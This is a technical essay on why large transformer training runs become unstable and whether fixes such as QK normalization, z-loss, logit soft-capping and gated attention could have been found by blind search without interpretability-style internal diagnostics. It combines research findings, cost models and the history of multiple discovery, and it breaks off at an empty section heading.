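# Internal diagnostics versus blind search in the discovery of fixes for unstable transformer training

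## How transformer training fails and which four remedies are at issue

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models and many image models. Training a large one can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. Sometimes training becomes unstable, and the loss (the number that training should steadily reduce) rises, spikes or grows without limit. QK normalization, z-loss, logit soft-capping and gated attention are four small design changes that now prevent much of this instability, and each takes only a few lines of code. It remains unsettled whether people would have found them by trying variants and comparing scores if nobody had measured what was happening inside the failing networks.

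A training run starts with random values for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and a very large body of text that engineers have split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step the model takes in a batch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over the batch, so better predictions mean a lower loss. The models in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on a family of openly released language models, use a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of about 12.4. The team's 375-billion-parameter model averaged 0.88 late in the first phase of its training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% on the correct token.

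At each step the training program also calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss (the gradient), and an optimizer, usually a version of Adam, shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. A rate that is too small wastes compute, and one that is too large makes the weights overshoot. For example, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}cw^2$ on a single weight $w$ is a valley with its floor at $w = 0$, and a larger $c$ makes it steeper. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta c$. The weight approaches zero as long as $\eta c$ stays below 2. Above 2, each step carries the weight past zero and leaves it farther away than before.

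### Attention logits and the softmax

A transformer is a stack of layers, and its attention layers are the ones that move information between tokens. Inside such a layer, each token has a vector (a list of numbers), and the layer multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. The result is an attention logit, a raw score for how much the second token matters to the first. The softmax function turns a row of these scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

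$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The layer's output for a token is the average of all the value vectors, using those weights. Each layer does several of these computations in parallel, each called an attention head.

The softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry, Dachapally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of scores 760, 752 and 750, which produce the same weights as 12, 4 and 2, namely 0.99962, 0.00034 and 0.00005. The gap between 760 and 752 is about 1% of the scores, but the exponential turns a gap of 8 into a ratio of almost 3,000 to 1. The top token then gets almost all the weight, a condition called softmax saturation.

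Adding a constant to every score therefore leaves the weights unchanged, but scaling the scores up widens the gaps between them. Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Methods of improving LLM training stability*, drew 16 random scores between −0.5 and 0.5 and scaled them up. At ten times the original size, all but five of the weights were close to zero, and at forty times, all but one were.

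A saturated softmax is hard to correct through further training. The sensitivity of a weight $p$ to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.0004 when $p$ is 0.9996, so the learning signal through that head shrinks by a factor of more than 600. But saturation does not fully explain the instability. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the softmax with a version of attention that scores each token pair on its own, and the logits still grew. They suspect the growth comes from the multiplication that produces the logits. Each logit is a product of two vectors that both depend on the weights, so if both vectors double in length, the logit quadruples.

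In a network of 10 million parameters, the same group set the largest attention logit to a series of values. The loss began to worsen at around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention layers.

### Output logits

The output layer is the other place where logits can grow. After the last transformer layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called the output logits, and a softmax turns these scores into next-token probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change these probabilities, so the prediction loss doesn't prevent the logits from all drifting up or down together.

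It is therefore odd that such drift breaks training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to rounding. Large runs do most of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 512 and 1,024, it can represent only every fourth whole number. If three tokens have scores of 760, 752 and 750, the first two scores are stored exactly but the third rounds to 752, which makes that token's probability about seven times too high. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues trained models of 28 million parameters far past the usual budget for that size. Runs that computed the output layer in bfloat16 eventually failed, while runs that used 32-bit numbers for that layer stayed stable across five random seeds. The models were tiny and the learning rates deliberately high,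 and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to large models in ordinary conditions.

### Slow divergence, loss spikes and their cost

Wortsman and colleagues distinguish slow divergence, in which the loss climbs and stays high, from fast loss spikes, in which it rises suddenly and often comes back down. Their experiments cover only slow divergence, so their results are at most indirect evidence about spikes.

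Slow divergence can come early or late. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) saw an image model's loss diverge after a few thousand steps because of very large attention logits. Problems in the output logits tend to appear near the end of training. Chen and colleagues call the worst cases time bombs. In one example, two of their 404-million-parameter models had almost the same loss for most of training, but then the loss of the one with the higher learning rate rose and did not recover.

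The K2 Team flags a spike when the loss at a given step exceeds its recent median by more than 5 times its typical fluctuation. The first phase of the 375-billion-parameter run lasted 210,000 steps and had 83 spikes in stretches of training that led to the final model, plus 184 in stretches that the team discarded. Model size alone doesn't predict the number of rollbacks (returns to a much earlier saved copy, for any reason). The team's 3.7-billion-parameter model needed one, the 7-billion-parameter model needed 43, and the 32-billion-parameter model needed 13.

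The causes of spikes are less clear than those of slow divergence. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a minimal example with two weights and the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$. The lowest points form a curved valley whose walls get steeper farther out. On a steep stretch, a learning rate that would be fine elsewhere makes the weights bounce from wall to wall in growing swings, as in the one-weight case above. Wortsman and colleagues describe how, in real networks, such swings can end in a flatter region where training settles again, which would explain why training recovers from so many spikes without intervention. According to the 2026 paper, whether spikes in large runs work this way is an open problem. Bad data can't fully explain them. Chen and colleagues report that when the team behind PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, replayed the batches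 that had preceded its spikes from different checkpoints (saved copies of the model), the spikes did not recur.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes runs of a chemistry model in which the loss spiked and further training did not bring it back down. Unless someone notices, such a run keeps using compute without converging.

*COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch sizes during training, reports that the PaLM team handled roughly 20 spikes by returning to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier and skipping the offending data. Each of these repairs lost little training. The K2 Team's deepest rollback in the first phase of its largest run was much longer, at 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of text. That is more text than Chen and colleagues used to train any one of their 404-million-parameter models. A run that fails permanently near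 its end wastes nearly all of its compute.

Teams also can't rely on testing their settings on a small model first. Wortsman and colleagues observed that training can become unstable at large scale with the same settings that worked at smaller scale. To get around this, they train small models at abnormally high learning rates until training fails in a similar way, a method that Rybakov, Chen and their colleagues also used.

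### The four remedies

QK normalization rescales the query and key vectors before the attention layer multiplies them, so the attention logits can no longer grow just because the vectors get longer. Z-loss keeps the output logits from drifting by adding a small penalty to the loss whenever the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, the sum in the formula above, moves away from zero. Logit soft-capping passes logits through a scaled tanh, an S-shaped curve that hardly changes small values and flattens large ones. It can be applied to the attention logits or the output logits. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), a report on Google DeepMind's open models, describes applying it to both, with a cap of 50 in the attention layers and 30 at the output.

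Gated attention multiplies the output of each attention head by a learned factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. This lets the network reduce a head's output after the softmax, without changing the logits. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that gating nearly eliminated loss spikes in their runs.

Rybakov and colleagues compared QK normalization and capping in the attention layers by training an 830-million-parameter language model at increasing learning rates. Without either remedy, the model trained at 0.006 and diverged at 0.008. It still trained at 0.04 with either remedy and at 0.06 with both. The group ran only one random seed per setting on a coarse grid of learning rates, so the exact ratios mean little, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

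### The question and why people disagree about it

Would engineers have found these four changes by blind search, trying modifications and keeping whatever improved the scores, without looking at activations inside the network? If so, how much more time and compute would they have needed? The answer bears on the wider claim that interpretability research (the study of what happens inside neural networks, which many people pursue for safety reasons) speeds up AI capabilities in general. Stable training is a capability gain that labs use every day, so if inspection was essential to it, it is a solid example of that claim.

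People disagree partly because nobody can rerun the history and the four remedies did not all reach common use by the same route. The changes also look easy to find by chance. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, notes that QK normalization takes two extra normalization layers and two lines of code to apply them. Research groups try modifications of that size all the time, and they also adopt and drop them for reasons unrelated to stability. For example, Raschka reports that Cohere left QK normalization out of its Tiny Aya model because it could interact badly with long texts.

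A rising loss shows that a run has failed, but not which layer failed or why. Comparing finished runs doesn't always show which change helped. The best comparison Raschka could find for QK normalization comes from the language model OLMo 2, but its developers had also moved other normalization layers, so he can't tell how much each change reduced the loss spikes.

The choice of test also affects which remedies look useful. After their stress test, Rybakov and colleagues trained the more stable variants at a normal learning rate of 0.0003 and compared them on perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. The plain model scored 11.19 and QK normalization scored 10.84, a gain larger than the 0.1 margin of error. Capping scored 11.24, no better than the plain model. Someone searching blindly at ordinary settings and comparing only final scores would have kept QK normalization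 without knowing what it was for, and discarded capping.

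## What counterfactual impact, internal diagnostics and blind search mean

The counterfactual impact of inspection is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Even if a blind searcher would have discarded capping, inspection may not have been essential, because someone else might have found capping or a substitute soon afterwards. The opening question of *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, rests on the idea that a discovery someone else was about to make probably had little counterfactual impact.

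For a training fix, the difference has two main parts. Delay avoided is the extra time people would have needed to find and adopt the fix, or another that works as well. Compute avoided is the extra processor time they would have spent on failed runs and fruitless experiments. A laboratory with many idle processors can test dozens of ideas at once, so blind search might use a lot of extra compute but add very little delay.

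Counterfactual impact differs from credit, which usually goes to whoever came first. Gregor Mendel worked out laws of heredity that other scientists ignored and then rediscovered decades later. A contributor to *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* points out that Mendel got credit for being first, but that his work doesn't seem to have changed much.

Counterfactual impact also differs from motive. A paper may open with a measurement that explains why its fix was needed, but people often don't write up their work in the order they did it. Even if the measurement did prompt the fix, it may have been unnecessary if a sweep would have produced the same fix a month later. And a measurement that no paper mentions as a motive may have led a laboratory to adopt one fix over others.

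Short delays can matter too. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion imagines that important discoveries must come in a fixed order, one per year, and that each is worth $1 billion a year. Whoever makes next year's discovery this year also brings forward all the later ones, which adds $1 billion every year. Training fixes don't fit this model well, because a laboratory without a good fix can still lower the learning rate or return to a checkpoint. The gain from finding a fix early depends on how much other work could not proceed without it.

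### How often a discovery has several finders

Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases, which Robert K. Merton later called multiples. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had only one finder. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again.

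If Merton was right, almost no discovery has a large counterfactual impact. But a list of multiples leaves out the people who worked on the same problem and failed, and Merton (1963) conceded in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that we usually don't know how many there were. He concluded that a discovery is "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody had properly identified, and that it could stop being inevitable if too few people worked on the problem.

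Clancy's review of innovation research, *How common is independent discovery?*, collects attempts to measure the rate directly, and most of the rates are low. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy estimates from this that a project had about a 2.5% chance of being beaten over its whole life. Hill and Stein, who studied protein structures between 1999 and 2017, found that 2.9% of the proteins had more than one independent team working on them.

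Clancy then converts these rates into delay. If one researcher drops an idea and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2% each year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. At 3% a year it is 54%, and at 10% a year it is 12%. Clancy chose the 10% figure for illustration, but there is evidence that important ideas attract more researchers. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

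Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reach a more Mertonian conclusion from citation data. They selected 12,564 influential papers that had displaced an earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper without citing what it built on. They counted papers that displaced the same earlier work as multiple discoveries. They conclude that breakthroughs do come in multiples. However, a few discoveries have very many finders, and this long tail contradicts Merton's own statistical model. Their test for a multiple is loose, since two papers can displace the same work without finding the same thing. The long tail still fits Clancy's view that rates of rediscovery vary enormously from one idea to another.

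Clancy concludes that ideas with visible promise have many potential finders, while the fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Any laboratory whose training run diverges knows that a fix would be valuable, so someone would very probably have found one. It is less certain that anyone would have found a particular fix, such as QK normalization. Henry and colleagues introduced it to improve translation between languages with little training data, and someone trying to stabilize a giant model had no obvious reason to read about it.

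### Three routes to a fix and three jobs for a diagnostic

People can arrive at a fix by three routes:

- **Diagnosis-led:** a team measures activations, attention logits or attention weights, finds where they go wrong, and designs a change to correct it.
- **Conjecture-led:** a team guesses at the mechanism from theory, proposes a change on the strength of that guess, and tests it on scores.
- **Sweep-led:** a team trains many variants that differ in one design choice and keeps the best, with or without an idea of why it works.

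A laboratory that never looks inside its networks can still take the conjecture-led and sweep-led routes.

The route describes only where the proposed fix came from. An internal diagnostic can also be useful after someone has proposed a fix, so its contribution depends on which of three things it did. It can suggest a fix that nobody had thought of, or help a team choose the right one from those already published. It can also give reason to expect that a fix that worked in a small model will work in a large one, for example because the same attention logits grow in both and the fix bounds them in both.

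A diagnostic can have a large counterfactual impact without producing a new idea, by leading a team to a fix in an old, neglected paper. Merton observed that scientists often publish new ideas that everyone overlooks, and that somebody has to rediscover these ideas before they have any effect.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose a team logs only the loss and the global gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient across all the weights. The gradient norm is a symptom signal, so a team that keeps whatever calms it is still searching blindly. In *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a rounding fault planted in its attention layers, and the loss diverged at around step 22,000. They also measured how evenly recent changes in the attention layers' weights were spread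 over different directions. This measure collapsed thousands of steps before the loss, the gradient norm or the weight norm showed a problem. Huang and colleagues knew what fault they had planted and had a healthy run for comparison, so a team with an unknown fault would find the warning harder to interpret.

Their measure isn't strictly an internal diagnostic, because it uses changes in weights rather than activations. But it can identify the part of the network that is failing, which no training-wide number can do, so it makes more sense to treat a team that uses it as able to see inside the network.

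A team might also normalize the queries and keys because it suspects softmax saturation, without ever measuring it. This is conjecture-led design, and the proposal can't be credited to inspection. Henry and colleagues came close to this case. They conjectured that unbounded attention logits limit the patterns a model can learn, and they judged their design by BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. They also compared attention heatmaps for four heads of one layer, but they called this comparison "obviously not systematic" and offered it as an intuition for the gain in BLEU.

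Simple arithmetic shows that a softmax saturates when the gaps between scores grow, but finding that a particular large model's attention logits reach the thousands requires measuring them. If a team's guess depends on someone else's published measurements, inspection contributed to the fix even though the team itself inspected nothing.

Finally, a team might try thirty variants, keep the winner, plot its attention logits and open the paper with the plots. The route is sweep-led, because the plots played no part in the search. The plots may still have an impact if they lead other laboratories to use the fix in larger models. Readers of the finished paper alone may be unable to tell this case from a diagnosis-led one, so the dates of experiments and earlier publications are better evidence than the paper's explanation of why the team tried the fix.

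### When a diagnostic is worth its cost

A simple model gives the size of the possible savings. Suppose each trial of a candidate fix costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The team always pays for one trial, and with probability $1-p$ it is then back where it started. The average number of trials $N$ therefore satisfies $N = 1 + (1-p)N$, so $N = 1/p$ and blind search costs $c/p$ on average. A diagnostic that costs $d$ and raises the chance of success to $q$ brings the average total to $d + c/q$. It is worth its cost when

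$$d < c\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{q}\right).$$

If $p = 1/30$ and $q = 1/3$, for example, the expected total is $30c$ for blind search and $d + 3c$ with the diagnostic, so the diagnostic is worth running if $d < 27c$. Blind search is also much less predictable. There is a 36% chance that 30 blind trials will all fail, and the team needs 68 blind trials to have a 90% chance of success, compared with six after the diagnostic.

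Merton described a scientific genius as equivalent to many less talented scientists, someone who speeds up discovery but is not indispensable to it. In this model, a diagnostic is likewise equivalent to 27 trials.

The saving shrinks if the team never retests a failed idea. If exactly one of 30 candidates works and the team tries them in random order, it needs 15.5 trials on average. If the diagnostic narrows the list to three, the average falls to two. The saving also shrinks if the diagnostic sometimes fails. In one row of the table below, the diagnostic gives no lead half the time, and the team goes back to blind search. In another, it gives a false lead half the time, and the team wastes ten trials before going back.

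| Assumption | Blind search | With the diagnostic | Worth its cost if $d$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1/30$, $q = 1/3$ | $30c$ | $d + 3c$ | $27c$ |
| One of 30 candidates works, no repeats | $15.5c$ | $d + 2c$ | $13.5c$ |
| No lead half the time | $30c$ | $d + 16.5c$ | $13.5c$ |
| False lead half the time | $30c$ | $d + 21.5c$ | $8.5c$ |
| Good fixes are common, $p = 1/4$ | $4c$ | $d + 3c$ | $c$ |

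So a diagnostic isn't worth running when trials take little work compared with measuring, when a large share of the obvious changes would work anyway, or when the measurement barely narrows the list. The work of measuring, $d$, can be substantial. Huang and colleagues note that the fast attention code in most large runs never stores the full table of attention logits, so engineers must modify that code or repeat the computation to find the largest logit. They consider both unacceptable in a large run. In a small test model, the same measurement takes little work, but so does each trial.

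The model assumes that the list of candidates includes a fix that works. If it doesn't, $p$ is zero and blind search never ends, so a diagnostic that suggests a new idea can be worth far more than any row of the table. When a team is predicting which fixes will hold at scale, each trial is a full-size run. Suppose half of the fixes that pass small tests fail in a full-size run, and knowing the mechanism cuts this to a quarter. The team would then need an average of 1.33 full-size runs instead of 2, and the compute saved would cover a lot of measurement.

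In the model, running trials in parallel shortens a blind search but doesn't reduce the compute it uses. Suppose a laboratory can run 30 independent trials at once, each with a 1-in-30 chance of success. It needs about 1.6 rounds on average, or about 47 trials. With the diagnostic, it almost certainly succeeds in one round. Searching blind therefore delays this laboratory by little more than half a round, minus whatever time the measurement takes.

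Nobody knows $p$ for any of the four remedies, because papers leave out most failed trials, much as Merton's lists left out the scientists who failed. The compute used in real sweeps gives some indication of $p$, but the model is mainly useful for showing which facts would change the answer.

### Two laboratories

Two hypothetical laboratories start on the same day with the same failing model, equal compute and equally able staff. Both can read about every method published up to that day. The open laboratory may measure anything. The blind laboratory sees only losses, scores and training-wide numbers such as the global gradient norm, and it can't read other people's measurements of what goes wrong inside failing networks. Each laboratory finishes when it completes a full-size run with a remedy it trusts enough to use again. The difference in time is the delay that inspection avoided, and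 the difference in processor hours is the compute that inspection avoided.

The blind laboratory can reason about the softmax, copy ideas from old papers and run ablation sweeps. It can also train small models at abnormally high learning rates and keep the variants that remain stable, since this stress test, from Rybakov and colleagues, requires only the loss. A fair assessment has to compare internal diagnostics with this kind of competent blind search rather than random tinkering.

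The two laboratories don't have to find the same fix. Li and colleagues remark that science would have advanced even if Alonzo Church's account of computation had prevailed over Alan Turing's. Similarly, if the open laboratory finds QK normalization and the blind one finds capping, the impact of inspection is only the difference between those two outcomes.

Scientific communities separated by war or politics offer a rough parallel. Clancy describes work by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War, when the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides also grew less alike each year, so the two sides drifted apart instead of making the same discoveries in parallel. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could help him with, then learned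 that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. The two laboratories would probably diverge less than these communities, which could choose their own problems, because the laboratories share a failing model and a strong reason to fix it.

For each remedy, the most useful evidence is whether it was published before anyone diagnosed the failure, whether it would have looked better on losses and scores alone, and whether anyone found it in a sweep. If someone did find it in a sweep, the blind laboratory could have too, leaving only the length of the delay to estimate.

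## QK normalization

Henry and colleagues published QK normalization in October 2020, more than two years before Google engineers used it to stabilize a very large image model, so the idea did not come from inspecting that model. Inspection may still have helped the engineers choose this fix over others, or trust it in a model too large for repeated trials.

### The two formulas

A query $q$ and a key $k$ are lists of $d$ numbers, and the standard attention logit is $q \cdot k/\sqrt{d}$. The dot product equals $\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\lVert q\rVert$ and $\lVert k\rVert$ are the lengths of the two vectors (their norms) and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Henry and colleagues keep the angle and discard the lengths. Their attention layer computes

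$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(g\,\hat{Q}\hat{K}^{\top}\right)V, \qquad \hat{q}_i = \frac{q_i}{\lVert q_i\rVert}$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all tokens. The hat means each row is divided by its length, and $g$ is a single learned number.

The layer needs $g$ because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, which makes the gaps between scores too small. If one key in a 75-token sentence points the same way as the query and the other 74 point the opposite way, the matching token gets only 9% of the attention without $g$. Henry and colleagues start $g$ at $\log_2(L^2-L)$, where $L$ is a length that 97.5% of the training sequences do not exceed. For $L = 75$ this is about 12.4, which gives the matching token almost all the attention.

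Djolonga and colleagues, the Google group behind the 22-billion-parameter image model ViT-22B, use layer normalization (LN) instead:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\mathrm{LN}(XW^Q)\,\mathrm{LN}(XW^K)^{\top}\right)V$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the token vectors entering the layer, and $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are the learned matrices that map them to queries and keys. Layer normalization usually subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The Google group leaves out the subtraction, so every query and key has length $\sqrt{d}$ before a learned scale is applied to each dimension. Two such vectors have a dot product of at most $d$, so the logit is at most $\sqrt{d}$. ViT-22B splits vectors of 6,144 numbers among 48 heads, which gives $d = 128$ and a largest logit of about 11 before the learned scales.

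In both versions the limit can still rise, because training can increase the learned scales. But longer queries and keys no longer increase the logits by themselves.

### Why attention logits grow

Without normalization, the logits for all the tokens at once are

$$L = \frac{XW_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

so their size depends on the product of the query weights and the key weights. This product creates a feedback loop, which Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *YuLan-Mini*, a report on a 2.42-billion-parameter language model, derive from the gradients. The loop is easiest to see with single numbers in place of matrices. If the logit is $s = w_q w_k x^2$, its sensitivity to $w_q$ is $w_k x^2$, and its sensitivity to $w_k$ is $w_q x^2$. Suppose that a larger $s$ lowers the loss. Each step of gradient descent then enlarges both weights, and each enlarged weight increases the other one's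 gradient.

The Adam optimizer weakens this loop because it takes steps of roughly the same size whether the gradient is large or small. The logit still moves faster as the weights grow. With $x = 1$ and steps of 0.01, two weights of 1 take the logit from 1 to about 1.02 in one step, while two weights of 10 take it from 100 to about 100.2, a change ten times as large. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, give the same result for full matrices:

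$$\Delta L \approx \frac{Q\,(\Delta K)^{\top} + (\Delta Q)\,K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Long queries amplify any change in the keys, and vice versa, so a learning rate that was safe early in training can become unsafe later.

*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) explains why training would lengthen the query and key vectors. If one token carries information that lowers the loss, training lengthens that token's key and the queries of the tokens that attend to it. A long key draws attention from every query, and a long query concentrates its own token's attention on a few keys. Tokens that receive little attention then contribute little to the weight updates, so the model has trouble learning from them later.

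### From translation to ViT-22B

Henry and colleagues, who worked at Cyndx Technologies, started from a 2019 translation model by Toan Nguyen and Julian Salazar. That model already normalized queries, keys and values, but before splitting them among the heads. A conjecture about saturation led Henry's group to make a small change, moving the normalization inside each head.

Henry and colleagues' evidence for QK normalization was an average gain of 0.928 BLEU over five language pairs. The pair with the least data, Galician to English, gained 2.20 points, and the other four gained between 0.45 and 0.68. The researchers had also replaced another normalization layer in the model, so QK normalization may not account for all of the gain. They made no claim about training stability, and they wondered whether the benefit would fade with more data. The models had at most 48 million parameters, and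 training all five took 100 hours in total.

A year later, a group at Microsoft Research Asia arrived at nearly the same formula by looking inside its models. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer V2*, compared the size of activations across the layers of an image model. In a large version, the layer with the largest activations exceeded the one with the smallest by a factor of about 10,000, and a version with 658 million parameters could not finish training. They first moved the normalization layers so that activations no longer piled up from layer to layer. They then saw that a few pairs of pixels dominated the attention maps in some heads, especially after this first change. To correct it they replaced the dot product with

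$$\frac{\cos(q_i, k_j)}{\tau} + B_{ij}$$

where $B_{ij}$ is a learned term for the relative position of the two pixels and $\tau$ is a learned number that stays above 0.01. With both changes, the 658-million-parameter model trained successfully. Since Liu and colleagues made both changes together in that test, it can't show whether cosine attention was necessary. Their reference list doesn't include the 2020 translation paper, so this looks like one of Merton's multiples, with one group led by conjecture and the other by diagnosis.

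QK normalization became well known after Djolonga and colleagues reported in February 2023 that it had fixed a training failure. They were scaling up an image model at a learning rate of 0.001. At around 8 billion parameters, the loss fell normally at first but began to climb within 2,000 steps. They found attention logits above 50,000 and attention weights concentrated almost entirely on one token. After they normalized the queries and keys, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without diverging, and they went on to train ViT-22B.

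They credit the fix to a then-unpublished paper by Justin Gilmer, Andrea Schioppa and Jeremy Cohen on instabilities in transformer training. Gilmer also co-authored the ViT-22B paper, which cites neither Henry and colleagues nor *Swin Transformer V2*, so it is unclear whether his group took the idea from earlier work or reinvented it after seeing the logits. If they reinvented it, inspection did lead them to the fix, but two other groups had already published it.

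### What the fallback would have cost

Before QK normalization, engineers who trained large image models lowered the learning rate. Djolonga and colleagues note that the original Vision Transformer team had cut the rate from 0.001 to 0.0004 by the time it reached ViT-H. A blind laboratory could have done the same, since this requires only a loss curve.

The final ViT-22B run took 177,000 steps, with about 65,000 images per step and 256 tokens per image. At 1,150 tokens per second per processor core, that comes to roughly 700,000 core-hours. In the earlier example of a single weight in a valley, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 means taking 2.5 times as many steps if the valley is very shallow. If the whole run behaved this way, the fallback would have added about a million core-hours. This estimate is pessimistic for a cut of that size, because steeper directions slow down less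 and a team can also accept a somewhat worse model. But a model much larger than ViT-H may need a deeper cut.

The direct evidence comes from much smaller models. Djolonga and colleagues retrained models up to ViT-L, a size below ViT-H. They trained one set without QK normalization, using lower learning rates at larger sizes, and another with QK normalization and a learning rate of 0.001 at every size. The normalized models did better by a margin that grew with size, which the group attributes mostly to the higher learning rate. The normalized models also used reduced-precision arithmetic, which confounds the comparison.

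Anson and Aitchison found something similar in language models of about 1 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 0.0003, every method of controlling the logits gave nearly the same loss. Raising the rate tenfold or more improved the results a lot, but only for the methods that kept training stable. So the fallback of a low learning rate works, but it leads to a worse model or a longer run, and this drawback seems to grow with scale.

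### Attention entropy collapse

A month after the ViT-22B paper, researchers at Apple diagnosed a closely related failure with a different measurement. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked the entropy of the attention weights,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_i) = -\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ puts on token $j$. Entropy is high when a token spreads its attention widely and falls to zero when it attends to only one token. Three equal weights have an entropy of 1.10. The saturated weights from the example with scores of 760, 752 and 750 have an entropy of about 0.004.

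In a well-tuned image model, the loss fluctuated when the attention entropy dipped. When the group doubled the learning rate, the entropy fell to near zero in all the attention layers and training diverged. The group also saw instability coincide with drops in entropy in several other kinds of model.

To test whether the link was causal, Zhai and colleagues made every attention logit ten times larger partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still ramping up, the entropy collapsed and training became unstable. The same intervention at epoch 50 reduced the entropy less, and the model recovered, although it ended up less accurate. They also measured the sharpness of the loss, its steepest curvature, which plays the role of $c$ in the one-weight example. Only the early intervention pushed the sharpness past the point at which steps overshoot. The experiment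 shows that inflating the logits is enough to destabilize training. It doesn't show that softmax saturation is what makes logits grow, and Wortsman and colleagues' test without a softmax suggests that it isn't.

Zhai and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the entropy. With $T$ tokens, the minimum behaves like $T\sigma e^{-\sigma}$ for large $\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ is the most that the product $W_KW_Q^{\top}$ can stretch a vector, multiplied by a factor for the size of the inputs. The minimum therefore falls exponentially as the weights grow, which is consistent with how suddenly the entropy collapses.

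Their remedy left the queries and keys alone and changed the weights. They replaced each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector and $\gamma$ is a learned number. They applied this to all the linear layers and removed the usual normalization layers. In a grid of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup, the standard model diverged in seven. The altered model trained in all eight, with an average accuracy of 81.4%.

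Measuring saturated attention therefore narrows the candidate fixes to changes that keep the logits small, but a team still has to run trials to choose among them.

### What a sweep would have seen

A laboratory without internal diagnostics would have had to notice QK normalization through its effect on scores. Most available comparisons at ordinary settings show small gains. For example, *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), a paper on models that keep learning as they read, reports that adding QK normalization to a 760-million-parameter recurrent model with some attention layers lowered the loss by 0.005. That is equivalent to a relative increase of about half a percent in the probability assigned to the correct token.

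Govindarajan and colleagues tried several versions of QK normalization on a very small image model, averaging three runs of each. The cosine version matched standard attention, and a version modelled on ViT-22B's scored one percentage point lower.

| Test | Measure | Without QK normalization | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues, average of five language pairs | BLEU (higher is better) | 30.35 | 31.28 |
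| Liu and colleagues, tiny model | Accuracy | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, base model | Accuracy | 83.8% | 84.1% |
| Govindarajan and colleagues, cosine version | Accuracy | 72.6% | 72.5% |
| Govindarajan and colleagues, ViT-22B version | Accuracy | 72.6% | 71.6% |
| *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, 760 million parameters | Loss (lower is better) | 2.814 | 2.809 |
| Rybakov and colleagues, 830 million parameters | Perplexity (lower is better) | 11.19 | 10.84 |

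A team would have rejected the ViT-22B version after testing it on small image models, but might have kept it after testing it on language models. Scores at ordinary settings are a weak guide to whether a fix works because the small models in these tests weren't failing.

Rybakov and colleagues' stress test at high learning rates gives a much clearer signal. A laboratory searching blind would very likely have kept QK normalization if it already had the method on its list and thought to run such a test.

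### Side effects and replacements

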